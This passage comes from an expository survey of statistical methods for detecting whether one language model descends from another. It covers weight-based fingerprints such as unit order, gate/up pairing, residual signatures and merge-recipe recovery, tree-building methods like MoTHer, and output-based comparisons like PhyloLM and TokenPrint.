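and compares *X* with a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per layer, which is the distribution *X* follows when the models are independent. Three p-values of 10% combine to 3.2%. Simply multiplying them would give 0.1%, which is too low, because many other sets of three p-values have a product at least that small.

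### Results on public models

Zhu and colleagues applied the test to 21 models with the architecture of Llama 7B. Developers had trained six of them from scratch and fine-tuned the rest from those six. The 21 models form 210 pairs, of which 69 are related and 141 are not. All 69 related pairs had p-values of about 10<sup>−308</sup> or less, near the smallest number ordinary computer arithmetic can represent. The p-values of the unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be.

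The table shows some of the comparisons with Llama 2 7B. Output divergence measures how much two models differ in the probabilities they give to the next token. It is shown as a logarithm, and a lower number means the outputs are more alike.

| Model | Related to Llama 2? | Output divergence (log) | p-value from unit order |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B (the original) | No | −11.10 | 0.60 |
| Amber | No | −10.69 | 0.36 |
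| OpenLLaMA | No | −8.38 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | −10.87 | about 10<sup>−308</sup> or less |
| Code Llama | Yes | −10.62 | about 10<sup>−308</sup> or less |
| Llemma | Yes | −10.24 | about 10<sup>−308</sup> or less |

The original LLaMA's outputs are closer to Llama 2's than any of these three descendants' outputs are, so no cutoff on output divergence could separate descendants from non-descendants. The order of the hidden units separates them easily, even for Llemma, which had trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2.

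The raw distance between two models' weights also becomes useful when it is compared with distances computed from the shuffled copies. Earlier researchers had dismissed raw distance because some related pairs were farther apart than unrelated ones. When Zhu and colleagues ranked it against the distances from 99 shuffled copies, every related pair got the lowest possible p-value, 0.01.

They also tested Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, against Llama 2 70B. The p-value was again about 10<sup>−308</sup> or less, while Palmyra-Fin-70B, which has the same architecture, had a p-value of 0.54. So Miqu and Llama 2 share weights, but the test doesn't show whether Mistral had permission to use them.

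In a harder check, Zhu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-weight models with the OLMo architecture on the same dataset, but with different random starts and data order. At four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens, the p-values from unit order ranged from 0.12 to 0.82, so the shared data produced no false match.

A p-value of 10<sup>−308</sup> applies only if the two models' starting weights were independent, and they might not have been. Developers often pick simple seeds. Thakur and Khoury, for instance, set theirs to 0 at the start of each of their benchmark scripts. Two large commercial models would share starting weights by accident only if their seeds, architectures and initialization code all matched, which is unlikely but far more likely than one in 10<sup>308</sup>. As with several indels in one gene, even a small doubt about independence raises the chance of a mistaken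 conclusion far above the p-value. The realistic risks are a shared seed, a mislabeled file or a bug, and agreement in another hundred layers would not reduce them.

### A test that tolerates reordering

Anyone can defeat the order test by shuffling the units, and the test requires two models of the same shape. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test, here called the pairing test, to avoid both problems.

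Llama and many other language models use gated hidden units. Each unit has two sets of incoming weights, called gate and up, and each set produces a number. The model applies a simple function to the gate number and multiplies the result by the up number to get the unit's value. Someone who moves a unit must move both sets together, or the model will compute something different. This pairing comes close to an ideal marker, one that was arbitrary when it arose but is harmful to change afterward.

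The pairing test runs the same text through both models. It matches A's units with B's using only the gate numbers, then matches them again using only the up numbers. If B's layer is a copy of A's, both matchings should pair A's unit 17, for example, with the same unit in B, even if its position has changed. The test measures how well the two matchings agree, again with a Spearman correlation.

However, the result is no longer an exact p-value. The shuffling argument proves that each matching is random when the models are unrelated, but not that the two matchings are independent of each other. If separate training runs tend to produce some of the same units, with similar gate and up weights, both matchings will find those units and agree, which would be a homoplasy. This seems to be rare, because the results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values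 would be. But those pairs come from only six families, which can be paired in only 15 ways.

The OLMo models give a small reason for caution. As training went on, the pairing test gave p-values of 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and finally 0.027. Four valid p-values would include at least one below 0.05 about 19% of the time if they were independent, so this may well be luck. But the same pattern would appear if two models trained on the same data slowly developed the same units. A longer run of this experiment would be useful, because it used only 18 billion tokens and commercial models train on trillions. Fully trained models such as OpenLLaMA and Amber show no such problem when compared with Llama 2, but they were trained on different data.

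Zhu and colleagues also ran the pairing test on the models in which they had replaced one layer's feed-forward part with a newly trained imitation. The imitation had twice as many units as the original, but the test still matched every replaced layer, with values below 10<sup>−170</sup> for all but one. That layer, which imitated its original poorly, had a value of about 10<sup>−26</sup>.

Zhu and colleagues rightly present this as robustness against someone trying to hide a copy. But the replaced parts contained no copied weights, so for those parts the match is also a false positive for weight descent. Apparently, a layer trained to reproduce another layer's outputs closely enough will rebuild many of that layer's units. This training requires the original layer's internal outputs, which an API customer never sees, so a match would still be good evidence that someone had access to the original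 weights.

The pairing test works on any two layers, so it can also trace where each part of a pruned model came from. Zhu and colleagues used it to match the layers of Llama 3.2 3B to those of Llama 3.1 8B. They made 896 comparisons and counted any value below 0.0001 as a match, so fewer than 0.1 false matches would be expected if the values behave like p-values. The matching layers were in the same order in both models. Layers 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the larger model had no match, as if Meta had removed every sixth layer starting with layer 11. Meta had also reduced each layer from 14,336 hidden units to 8,192, and the remaining units came from all over the original layer.

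The test matched 13 of the 16 layers in the smaller Llama 3.2 1B. Layers 7 to 11 came from layers 9, 12, 15, 18 and 21 of the larger model, and the last two came from layers 31 and 32. If the spacing continued, the three unmatched layers came from layers 24, 27 and 30, and later training changed them too much for the test to match them.

### Comparing the weights themselves

A simpler approach is to join all of a model's weights into one vector and compare its direction with that of another model's vector. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this in *HuRef* for LLaMA 7B and ten of its descendants, and found cosine similarities between 0.995 and 0.999. Four independently trained models scored between 0.003 and 0.015. Most weights are about as likely to be negative as positive, so this comparison largely avoids the shared average that misled Solar's accuser.

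Two random vectors with seven billion entries would typically have a cosine within about 0.00001 of zero. Even the lowest of those four scores between unrelated models is more than two hundred times that, so the models must have something slight in common, perhaps their LayerNorm weights.

Fine-tuning can hardly change the direction of a model's weight vector without ruining the model. When Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA with an added penalty for keeping its original direction, its performance fell to the level of random guessing. But the direction depends on the order of the weights, so shuffling the hidden units changes it without harming the model.

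Published figures also differ on how well the direction survives heavy retraining. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a cosine of 0.01 between Llama 2 and Llemma, whereas *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.51 for the same pair. The lower figure is suspicious because *REEF* also reports only 0.025 for WizardMath, which had trained on just 1.8 billion further tokens and matched Llama 2 at 0.999 on another weight-based measure. One possible cause is that the developers added tokens to the vocabulary. That would shift every later entry in the long vector, so the comparison would pair up the wrong weights.

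Multiplying certain tables of weights together removes the dependence on position. Suppose someone disguises a model by multiplying its query table *W*<sub>Q</sub> by an invertible matrix *C*, and makes the opposite change to its key table *W*<sub>K</sub>. Both tables now look different, but

(*W*<sub>Q</sub>*C*)(*C*<sup>−1</sup>*W*<sub>K</sub><sup>T</sup>) = *W*<sub>Q</sub>*W*<sub>K</sub><sup>T</sup>

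so their product is the same as before. HuRef compares three products of this kind, which also include the embeddings. LLaMA's descendants scored between 0.91 and 0.9995, and the unrelated models no higher than 0.03. (Zeng and colleagues also convert the products into computer-generated pictures of dogs, so that a company can publish a fingerprint without revealing its weights. In a study with 72 people, participants answered about 95% of the questions about the pictures correctly.)

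Heavy retraining weakens this marker. Zhang and colleagues measured a score of 0.50 for a Chinese version of Llama 2 trained on 13 billion more tokens, 0.26 for Code Llama after 500 billion, and 0.23 for Llemma. A score of 0.23 would still be convincing if unrelated models never exceeded 0.03. But Chen, Shang and Liu found an outlier: Llama 2 and DeepSeek LLM, which are unrelated, scored 0.385, higher than Llama 2 scored with its descendants Code Llama and Llemma.

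### Residual signatures and distilled students

Thakur and Khoury's centered residual signatures, published in August 2026, also use products of weights. In most language models, each part of a layer calculates a correction and adds it to the *d* numbers passing through. For the feed-forward part, let *W*<sub>in</sub> be the weights going into the hidden units and *W*<sub>out</sub> the weights coming out. The product *M* = *W*<sub>out</sub>*W*<sub>in</sub> is a table with *d* rows and *d* columns, and it doesn't depend on the order of the hidden units.

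Training gives this product large values along its diagonal. Because this happens in all the language model families that Thakur and Khoury examined, it is no evidence of descent. A test based on the diagonal alone had an AUROC of 0.417. AUROC is the chance that a random related pair scores higher than a random unrelated pair, so guessing would give 0.5. They therefore subtract the average of the diagonal,

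*R* = *M* − (tr(*M*)/*d*) · *I*

where tr(*M*) is the sum of the diagonal entries and *I* is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. What remains is specific to the individual model. The lineage score is the average cosine similarity between the two models' versions of *R*, layer by layer. In a test on small models, this subtraction reduced the average similarity of independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015. It is the same remedy as centering the LayerNorm weights in the Solar case.

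The small models had about 30 million weights each and used the GPT-2 architecture:

| Relation to the original | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized | 6 | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuned with an adapter, then merged | 3 | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuned | 3 | 0.980 |
| Pruned by 30–70% | 9 | 0.937 |
| Distilled student with a fresh start | 3 | 0.002 |
| Independent | 21 | 0.003 |

The distilled students score no higher than independently trained models, as they should if the marker tracks descent through weights. But these students were a weak test, because they chose the same next token as their teacher 79% of the time, only 1.4 percentage points more often than the independently trained models did. A student that had learned much more from its teacher would be a better test, though it isn't obvious how learning from outputs alone could reproduce the arbitrary details of *R*.

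On full-sized models, Llama 2's chat version and Vicuna scored above 0.99 against Llama 2 7B, and Code Llama scored 0.336 even after 500 billion tokens of further training. None of seven unrelated models with the same shape scored above 0.0004, about 1/840 of Code Llama's score. This separates Code Llama from unrelated models far more clearly than HuRef's products did, but seven models are too few to exclude an outlying pair like Llama 2 and DeepSeek LLM. The method requires both models to have the same number of layers and the same width, so it could not have compared Llama 3.2 with Llama 3.1.

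### Singular values and the geometry of activations

Some fingerprints summarize the weights or their effects instead of comparing them directly. A table of weights stretches the numbers that pass through it by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. A table that doubles lengths in one direction and halves them in another has singular values 2 and 0.5, whichever directions those are.

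Wang and colleagues use the largest singular values because fine-tuning mostly alters the small ones. They calculate these values for products of attention weights, to cancel out changes that disguise a model's origin, and use an alignment program to pair up layers when one model is deeper than the other. Their more detailed score was at least 0.88 for every descendant of Llama 2 and Mistral in their main comparison. Llemma scored 0.95, and a version of Llama 2 with only 1.3 billion weights scored 0.89. The four comparisons between unrelated models scored between 0 and 0.50.

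Singular values survive well, but they are less arbitrary than the order of the units, and they omit the directions, which two unrelated models would be least likely to share. Wang and colleagues attribute the large singular values to knowledge gained in pretraining, and developers who train on similar text might give their models similar knowledge. Their simpler score also reduces each layer to one average per product and compares the resulting curves. HonestAGI's measure did much the same, so a trend shared by unrelated models could mislead this score too. Thakur and Khoury's basic comparison of singular values had an AUROC of only 0.73 on their small GPT-2 models.

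REEF compares two models' activations, the numbers a model calculates while it processes text. Zhang and colleagues give both models the same 200 statements and record the activations in one layer of each. For each model, they build a table of how similar its activations are for every pair of statements. The REEF score is the cosine similarity between the two tables after centering. Since the tables describe relations between statements, the order and number of units in a layer don't matter.

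In the first test, descendants of Llama 2 averaged 0.96 and unrelated models averaged 0.24. Llemma scored 0.996, so even its long retraining had barely changed this feature. Wang and colleagues then repeated the test with Mistral 7B as the reference. Mistral's descendants scored between 0.85 and 0.89, but two unrelated models, Yi 1.5 and Qwen2.5, scored 0.83 and 0.75. A cutoff chosen for Llama 2 would have misclassified both unrelated models as descendants of Mistral.

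The same problem may affect Zhang and colleagues' own figures. FuseLLM has nearly the same weights as Llama 2, and its developers trained it on the combined outputs of Llama 2, OpenLLaMA and MPT. Its REEF score is 0.9996 with Llama 2 and 0.67 with OpenLLaMA, and Zhang and colleagues count the second score as a correct identification of a source. But two vectors with a cosine of 0.9996 point in almost the same direction, so they must have nearly the same cosine with any third vector. If all the scores used the same statements and the same layer, Llama 2 must score between 0.65 and 0.69 with OpenLLaMA, although neither descends from the other. In that case, 0.67 is the background score for these two families and isn't evidence that FuseLLM learned from OpenLLaMA.

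REEF is more useful for ranking candidate parents than for deciding whether two models are related. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested it on 22 models with known parents and included close relatives of those parents as decoys. REEF ranked the true parent first for 15 of the 22 models and in the top three for 21.

### How the markers compare

The features that survive retraining best are often the least arbitrary. Activation geometry barely changes during fine-tuning because it reflects how a model represents text, but unrelated models can share it for the same reason. The order of hidden units is arbitrary and also survives retraining, because training favors no particular order and cannot change the existing one.

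The token preferences that Li and colleagues traced to the random seed may also avoid this problem. But shared preferences, like a match in unit order, show only that two models had the same random start.

The table scores each marker against the first three premises of the argument for descent.

| Marker | Arbitrary? | Chance of a repeat small and known? | Survives later training? |
|---|---|---|---|
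| Order of hidden units | Yes | Yes, exactly, if the random starts were independent | Yes, even in Llemma |
| Pairing of gate and up weights | Mostly | Apparently small, but without proof | Yes, and usually survives pruning |
| Direction of all the weights | Mostly | Apparently small, from four unrelated models | Yes after light training; disputed after heavy training |
| HuRef's products | Mostly | Usually small, with one large outlier | Weakly in Llemma |
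| Centered residual signatures | Yes, after centering | Apparently tiny, from seven unrelated models | Yes, but weaker in Code Llama |
| Singular values | Doubtful | Not well known | Yes |
| Activation geometry | No | No, it varies greatly between families | Yes, almost unchanged |
| Token preferences from the seed | Yes | Depends on how often developers reuse seeds | Apparently |

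## Telling ancestor from descendant, and finding the parents of a merged model

A match between the weights of models A and B is consistent with three histories: B may descend from A, A may descend from B, or both may descend from a third model. Almost all the scores described so far stay the same when A and B are swapped, so they can't distinguish these histories. If A's developer accuses B's developer of copying, the second history would mean that the accuser copied, and the third would mean that neither copied the other.

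Comparing the distances between more models can show which model links the others, but not which came first. Suppose that X, Y and Z are related. Separate rounds of fine-tuning usually change the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, so if Y is a distance of 1 from both X and Z, then X and Z are about √2, or 1.4, apart. These distances show that Y links the other two, but they would be the same if X were the parent of Y and Y the parent of Z, if the order were reversed, or if Y were the parent of both.

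The investigator still needs to know the root, the oldest model in the family. Every link in the tree runs away from the root, from parent to child. Ogawa and colleagues linked models by the distance between their weights and recovered every link in all 25 of their test trees, so knowing the root would have been enough to identify every parent.

### Ways to find the root

Biologists root a tree with an outgroup. The outgroup for a family of models has to come from inside that family, because an unrelated model shares no ancestor with the others and its arbitrary features are not older forms of theirs.

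Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, use a third relative in roughly this way. To decide whether A or B is the parent, they add a witness, W, from the same family. They calculate the cosine between the change in weights from A to B and the change from A to W, then the cosine between the changes from B to A and from B to W. The model with the lower cosine is the predicted parent. If A is the parent of both B and W, the two changes from A are nearly perpendicular, so their cosine is close to 0. The two changes from B overlap because both lead back toward A, and their cosine is 1/√2, or about 0.71, if B and W are equally far from A.

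On 176 language models from 16 families, this rule picked the right parent in 95.3% of decisions using one witness and 99.4% when averaging over all available witnesses. It tends to fail when the witness has changed far more than the child, or when both have changed in similar directions.

However, the rule names as the parent whichever of the two models lies between the other and the witness. Suppose that B is a fine-tune of A, and W is a fine-tune of B. Then the changes from B are the perpendicular ones, and the rule wrongly names B as the parent of A. To avoid this, the witness must have branched off before B arose, as an outgroup must. This problem rarely arose in the test, because most of the models were direct fine-tunes of their family's base. For the same reason, the 95.3% figure mostly reflects how well the rule tells a base from its fine-tune. Li and colleagues also tried to tell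 parent-and-child pairs from siblings, which matters more when two companies both started from a public model. The accuracy was 82.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Release dates are a simpler guide. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, examined more than 400,000 documented relationships on Hugging Face and found that the parent had the earlier upload date in 99.73% of them. But a model may be uploaded long after it was trained. A company may keep a model private for months, and someone who obtained a leaked copy could publish a descendant first. Of the 33,870 parent models that the researchers identified, 1,612 had disappeared from the site, and if someone uploads one of these again, it will have a later date than its children. Even reliable dates only rule out that the earlier model came from the later one. They can't show whether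 the later model came from the earlier one or whether both came from a common parent.

A third approach is to find a statistic that always moves in the same direction during training, so that it can show which model came earlier. Ogawa and colleagues use the raised probability that models give to examples from their own or their ancestors' fine-tuning. Their main method, TRACE-Edge, needs those probabilities but not the weights. It identified the right parent for 74% of models when the researchers used the actual training examples, and for 56% when they used similar examples that the models had not trained on. They also had to specify which model was the root.

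### MoTHer: building a whole family tree

MoTHer, a method by Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen for recovering forests of models, combines distances with a clock of this kind.

1. Measure the distance between every two models' weights, and use these distances to sort the models into families.
2. Within each family, treat a short distance as evidence of a direct link. For LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning, use the rank of the change instead, which is the number of independent directions in which it alters a table of weights. A child made with rank 8 differs from its parent by a rank of at most 8, but it can differ from a sibling made with rank 16 by as much as 24.
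3. Calculate each model's kurtosis, which measures how much of the variation in its weights comes from a few extreme values. For one layer with weights *w* and average *μ*, it is

   kurtosis = average of (*w* − *μ*)<sup>4</sup> / (average of (*w* − *μ*)<sup>2</sup>)<sup>2</sup>

In the researchers' experiments, kurtosis rose during pretraining and fell during fine-tuning, so among fine-tuned models, the one with the higher kurtosis is probably the older. The method scores each possible parent-child pair by the distance between the two models, plus a penalty if their kurtosis suggests that the child is older than the parent. It then finds the minimum directed spanning tree, which is the tree with the lowest total score in which one model is the root and every other model has exactly one parent.

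In an invented example with the three models from before, X has the highest kurtosis, Z has the lowest, and the penalty is 0.3.

| History | Total distance | Links against the kurtosis | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Y → X and Y → Z | 2.0 | 1 | 2.3 |
| X → Y and X → Z | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Z → Y → X | 2.0 | 2 | 2.6 |

Distance alone leaves three of these histories tied, and the kurtosis breaks the tie.

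Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen tested MoTHer on sets of 105 vision models. Each set held five families, each with a base model, four children and sixteen grandchildren. MoTHer found every parent when the models used LoRA with varying ranks, and 94% of parents when ordinary fine-tuning had changed all the weights. On a larger tree with five generations, it found 79%.

The main weakness is that kurtosis moves in opposite directions in pretraining and fine-tuning, so the investigator has to know which kind of training each model went through. For five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, the researchers treated the later versions as continued pretraining and reversed the signal. MoTHer then got every link right except one, making version 1.4 a child of version 1.3 instead of its sibling. If they had treated the later versions as ordinary fine-tunes, the signal would have indicated the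 wrong direction of descent. In a dispute, the two sides often disagree about how the accused company trained its model.

Kurtosis also does much worse on models that other people made. In Li and colleagues' tests, it correctly identified the parent in 74.4% of pairs, and the full MoTHer method found the base in only 3 of 16 language model families.

The Atlas project replaced kurtosis with upload dates for this reason. Horwitz and colleagues also added rules based on how people use Hugging Face. The method assumes that exact duplicates and quantized copies have no children, which was true of 99.41% of the quantized models in their records. It also distinguishes checkpoints saved during one training run, each the child of the one before, from siblings trained with slightly different settings. Checkpoints that are close together in time are also close in weights, and this pattern is much weaker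 among siblings.

| Family | MoTHer | Atlas method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33% | 79% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19% | 80% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 51% | 85% |

This is a large improvement, but much of it comes from information outside the weights. The Atlas method had the upload dates and took the parents of many merged models from their documentation. Without the rule about quantized copies, its accuracy on the Llama family fell from 80% to 37%. This kind of information is a sensible basis for mapping a public site, but it would be little use against someone hiding a model's origin. A method that gets about one parent in five wrong is also too unreliable to support an accusation.

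### Measuring how close two models are

A more precise measure of similarity still doesn't show which model descends from the other. In August 2026, Chen, Shang and Liu published two scores of how closely two models are related. The first, called Trace, takes the square root of the sum of the squared singular values of each table of weights, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared weights. It then correlates the two models' values across layers.

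They ran Trace on the 27 independent pairs and 20 shared-base pairs they also used to test HonestAGI's measure, and on 10 pairs of different-sized models from the same series. Counting each pair again after adding random noise to the weights brings their total to more than 110. Every pair with a shared base scored at least 0.997, and no other pair scored above 0.930. Trace was worse at separating same-series pairs from independent ones, with an AUROC of 0.850. That task has little to do with descent, because a developer may train each size in a series from its own random start.

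Some pairs labeled as same-series may be related by descent, though. Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B have that label, but they scored 0.67 on another measure, which compares attention weights. None of the other nine same-series pairs scored above 0.09. A likely explanation is that Mistral built Mixtral from Mistral 7B's weights.

The second score, subspace alignment, compares the main directions in which each table stretches the numbers passing through it. It falls as fine-tuning continues. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.976 against a version fine-tuned on a tenth of a public instruction dataset, and 0.889 against one fine-tuned on all 52,000 examples. Swapping the two models doesn't change the score, so it measures how far apart they are but doesn't show which came first. It also isn't a reliable measure of how much training occurred, since storing the weights of Qwen2.5 7B in four-bit form lowered the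 score to 0.357 without any training.

### Merged models

MoTHer's trees cannot represent merges, but in a small separate experiment Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen averaged pairs of unrelated vision models and then fine-tuned the results. By comparing cosines, they identified both parents every time. But the cosines did not reliably indicate each parent's share. One equal blend had a cosine of 0.976 with one parent and 0.192 with the other, probably because the first parent's weights were about five times as large overall.

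Most real merges are harder to trace because the parents are fine-tunes of the same base and already look almost identical. In July 2026, Bin Adil and Aamir released modelDNA, a tool that can work out the recipe of such a merge. It reads only 32 blocks of 16,384 weights from each table of weights in a model, or about half a million weights per table. A random-number generator picks the positions, but its seed depends only on the table's layer and its role in the model, so the tool reads exactly the same positions in any two models with the same shape. For a model with seven billion weights, sampling cuts the download from about 15 gigabytes to between 100 and 300 megabytes.

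Before trying to separate a merged model into its parents, modelDNA checks whether two models are related at all, using four of the weight comparisons described earlier, including HonestAGI's curves and singular values. Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on 13 models whose publishers had documented their parents. The tool ranked the true parent first for all 13, with probabilities of at least 0.94. At its cutoff of 0.90, it reported no match for any of 107 unrelated pairs, but that is too few to establish a very low false positive rate. The highest-scoring unrelated pair reached 0.66, which the tool labels as suggestive (0.50 to 0.90).

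Bin Adil and Aamir's benchmark left out the hardest comparisons because it, reasonably, did not count close relatives of the true parent as unrelated. The lack of false positives therefore doesn't show whether the tool would mistake a sibling for a parent. In a separate test, the tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, which its developers had made by expanding a 32-layer model to 48 layers, so failure to find a match is not evidence that a model was trained from scratch.

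### Recovering the recipe

A simple merge applies the same blend to every weight in a table, so it applies to the sampled weights too. If one parent has 0.50 at some position, the other has 0.54 and the merged model has 0.51, the first parent's share is three quarters:

0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.54 = 0.51

With half a million positions, modelDNA finds the shares that leave the smallest total squared error.

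The difficulty is that the parents' samples are so alike, with cosines of 0.99 or more, that an ordinary fit can barely tell which parent contributed what. Bin Adil and Aamir solve this by requiring the shares to add up to 1. Let *C* be the base's sample, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> the parents' samples, and *y* the merged model's. If the parents' shares are *α*<sub>1</sub> and *α*<sub>2</sub>, the base gets whatever is left, 1 − *α*<sub>1</sub> − *α*<sub>2</sub>, and the equation becomes

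*y* − *C* = *α*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *C*) + *α*<sub>2</sub>(*x*<sub>2</sub> − *C*)

With the base model's weights subtracted, the fit compares only the changes that fine-tuning made. The two parents' changes are usually close to perpendicular, so their shares are easy to separate. Suppose the base has the values (100, 100) at two positions, the parents have (101, 100) and (100, 101), and the merged model has (100.7, 100.3). Subtracting the base leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the parents and (0.7, 0.3) for the merged model, so the shares are 70% and 30%.

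The shares can also help show which model is the descendant. If M is an equal blend of A and D, then A = 2M − D, so A could also be described as a merge of M and D, but D's share would be −1. An ordinary blend has only positive shares, so this suggests that M is the merged model. It isn't proof, because some developers deliberately subtract one model's changes from another.

Bin Adil and Aamir checked the method against merges with published recipes. NeuralPipe-7B blends two fine-tunes of Mistral in proportions that vary from layer to layer. The recovered shares for its attention weights followed the published curve with a correlation of 0.999. The result for Monarch-7B, a merge of three models, was also close:

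| | Published share | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| First parent | 0.36 | 0.371 |
| Second parent | 0.34 | 0.347 |
| Third parent | 0.30 | 0.291 |
| Base | 0 | −0.01 |

Even so, modelDNA labeled Monarch-7B ambiguous. The tool calls a model a merge only if a blend of parents removes at least 30% of the error that the best single parent leaves. A fine-tune that isn't a merge typically gets about 25%, because adding a second candidate always improves the fit a little. Monarch-7B got only 22%. Two of its parents had changed in almost the same way, and its merge recipe randomly discarded some of the parents' changes, which added noise. So the tool can recover the right proportions for a known merge even when it can't show that the model is a merge.

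The results also depend on the list of candidates. AlphaMonarch-7B is a fine-tune of Monarch-7B, and when Bin Adil and Aamir included Monarch-7B as a candidate alongside two decoys, the fit correctly gave it a share of 100%. When they replaced these candidates with older ancestors, one grandparent received 44%. The tool did not classify this as a merge, but a reader could still mistake the 44% for the grandparent's share in one. An accuser's model could likewise receive a large share because the real parent is a private model missing from the list.

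## Evidence from a deployed model's outputs alone

An accuser who can only query a model has to rely on its answers and, if the API provides them, the probabilities of those answers. Some methods measure how similar two models' answers are overall. Others test for specific features that an unrelated model is unlikely to produce.

### A genetic distance between models

Population geneticists compare two populations by how often each variant of a gene, called an allele, occurs in them. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) applies this method to language models. It treats a prompt, such as the opening of a solution to a math problem, as a gene, and the token that the model produces next as an allele. The model corresponds to a population because it can produce different tokens for the same prompt, much as members of a population carry different alleles.

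Let *P*<sub>A</sub>(*a*|*g*) be the share of model A's answers to prompt *g* that are *a*. The similarity of models A and B is

*S* = Σ *P*<sub>A</sub>(*a*|*g*) · *P*<sub>B</sub>(*a*|*g*) / √(Σ *P*<sub>A</sub>(*a*|*g*)<sup>2</sup> × Σ *P*<sub>B</sub>(*a*|*g*)<sup>2</sup>)

where each sum runs over all the prompts and all the answers. The distance is −ln *S*. Suppose there is one prompt, "I", which A continues with "like" 75% of the time and "prefer" 25% of the time, while B is evenly split. Then *S* is 0.5/√(0.625 × 0.5), or 0.89, and the distance is 0.11.

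The score is again a cosine similarity between vectors with no negative entries, so any continuation that most models favor raises the score of every pair. Yax and colleagues therefore avoid prompts like "May the force be with", which every model would finish the same way. Instead, they use recent math and programming tests and cut each text off after 20 to 100 characters. They also compare only the first four characters of each answer, because one model may produce "Biden" as a single token and another as "Bi" and "den".

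With 128 prompts and 32 answers to each, the method takes 4,096 short queries per model. Yax and colleagues ran it on 111 open models and 45 closed ones, then used neighbor joining, a standard method in genetics, to turn the distances into trees. The trees grouped most models with their own families, such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom. In a smaller test on five descendants of Mistral 7B with a known history, the tree from the math prompts matched the true branching exactly, while the tree from the programming prompts had the right shape but the wrong root.

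Some of the groupings did not reflect copied weights. The tree mixed together OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models, which come from three different organizations but were each trained on their own version of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. Chat services also add hidden text to the user's prompt, so the models weren't all completing the same "gene". Yax and colleagues put 31 of the closed models in a separate tree for this reason.

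These trees group models by similarity, which is weaker evidence of descent than shared derived traits. Neighbor joining can allow for lineages that change at different rates, so it can avoid the mistake of grouping crocodiles with lizards. But it turns any table of distances into a single tree, even when the models have no common ancestor. It also gives a match the same weight whether the models inherited the answer, learned it from the same web page, or both got the question right. There is no outgroup to show which answer is older. The method also places every model at a tip, including Mistral 7B, which is the ancestor of several others.

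The distances also predict how models score on standard tests of ability, with an average correlation of 0.68 between predicted and actual scores. That may make them useful for inexpensive evaluation, but it is a reason to doubt them as markers of descent, because useful traits are often homoplasies.

### When shared data looks like shared weights

In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured how much of the resemblance between models can come from shared data. They gave each model 250 fixed prompts, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is", and listed its 20 most likely next tokens for each prompt. The score for two models is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one list, averaged over the prompts. If two lists of 20 share ten tokens, the score for that prompt is 10/30, or 0.33.

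A corrected score subtracts the overlap that remains when the two models answer different prompts. This removes the overlap caused by tokens that both models favor regardless of the prompt.

| Relation between the two models | Score | Corrected score | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained separately on identical data | 0.48 | 0.35 | 3 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 0.39 | 0.33 | 3 |
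| Different sizes in one series | 0.38 | 0.28 | 36 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 0.37 | 0.25 | 30 |
| No relationship on record | 0.22 | 0.17 | 418 |

These scores come from a layer near the end of the network, so computing them requires the weights. A version that uses only the final output separates families slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.90 against 0.86, and still reaches 0.87 with just the top five tokens.

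In the first two rows, three Pythia models of different sizes, trained separately on the same texts, were more similar to one another than three fine-tuned models were to the bases whose weights they had inherited. This doesn't establish that sharing data usually makes two models more alike than sharing weights does, because each row has only three pairs and the correction nearly eliminates the difference. The fine-tunes were also unusual. DeepSeek had made them by training Qwen and Llama models on the output of its reasoning model R1. They scored 0.57, 0.31 and 0.29, whereas Qwen2.5-32B and its ordinary chat version scored 0.81.

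The ranges overlap, though, which makes it harder to prove descent from a score. GPT-2 and OPT, which OpenAI and Meta trained independently on overlapping web text, scored 0.40, higher than two of the three real descendants. Models with different architectures can also match. RWKV is a recurrent network, while the others are transformers, but versions trained on the same collection of text as Pythia had a corrected score of 0.43 with Pythia at the output, compared with 0.15 for models with no documented relationship.

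The method is better at narrowing a list of candidates than at identifying the true base. When Wu and colleagues looked for the base models of five DeepSeek fine-tunes among 33 candidates, the true base ranked first once and second four times. Two of the models that ranked above it were chat versions of the same base.

Wu and colleagues conclude that output behavior can reveal overlapping training data but can't establish how the overlap arose. They prove that if copying weights and sharing data would lead to the same measured outputs, no score calculated from those outputs can distinguish them. This is true, but it applies only where the two histories give the same measurements. They nearly do for general-knowledge prompts. Zhu and colleagues similarly found that the original LLaMA's outputs were closer to Llama 2's than the outputs of Llama 2's own descendants were. Outputs that shared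 data is unlikely to explain would be better evidence.

### Testing against unrelated models

One remedy is to measure how often unrelated models agree with the suspect and ask whether the alleged parent agrees more. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, do this as follows:

1. Send the same random prompts to the suspect, the alleged parent and a set of control models that are known not to be the suspect's ancestors.
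2. Record each model's most likely next token, and calculate how often the parent and each control agree with the suspect.
3. Use a z-test, which compares two proportions, to check whether the parent's rate of agreement is significantly higher than each control's. The overall significance level is 5%, with an adjustment for making several comparisons.

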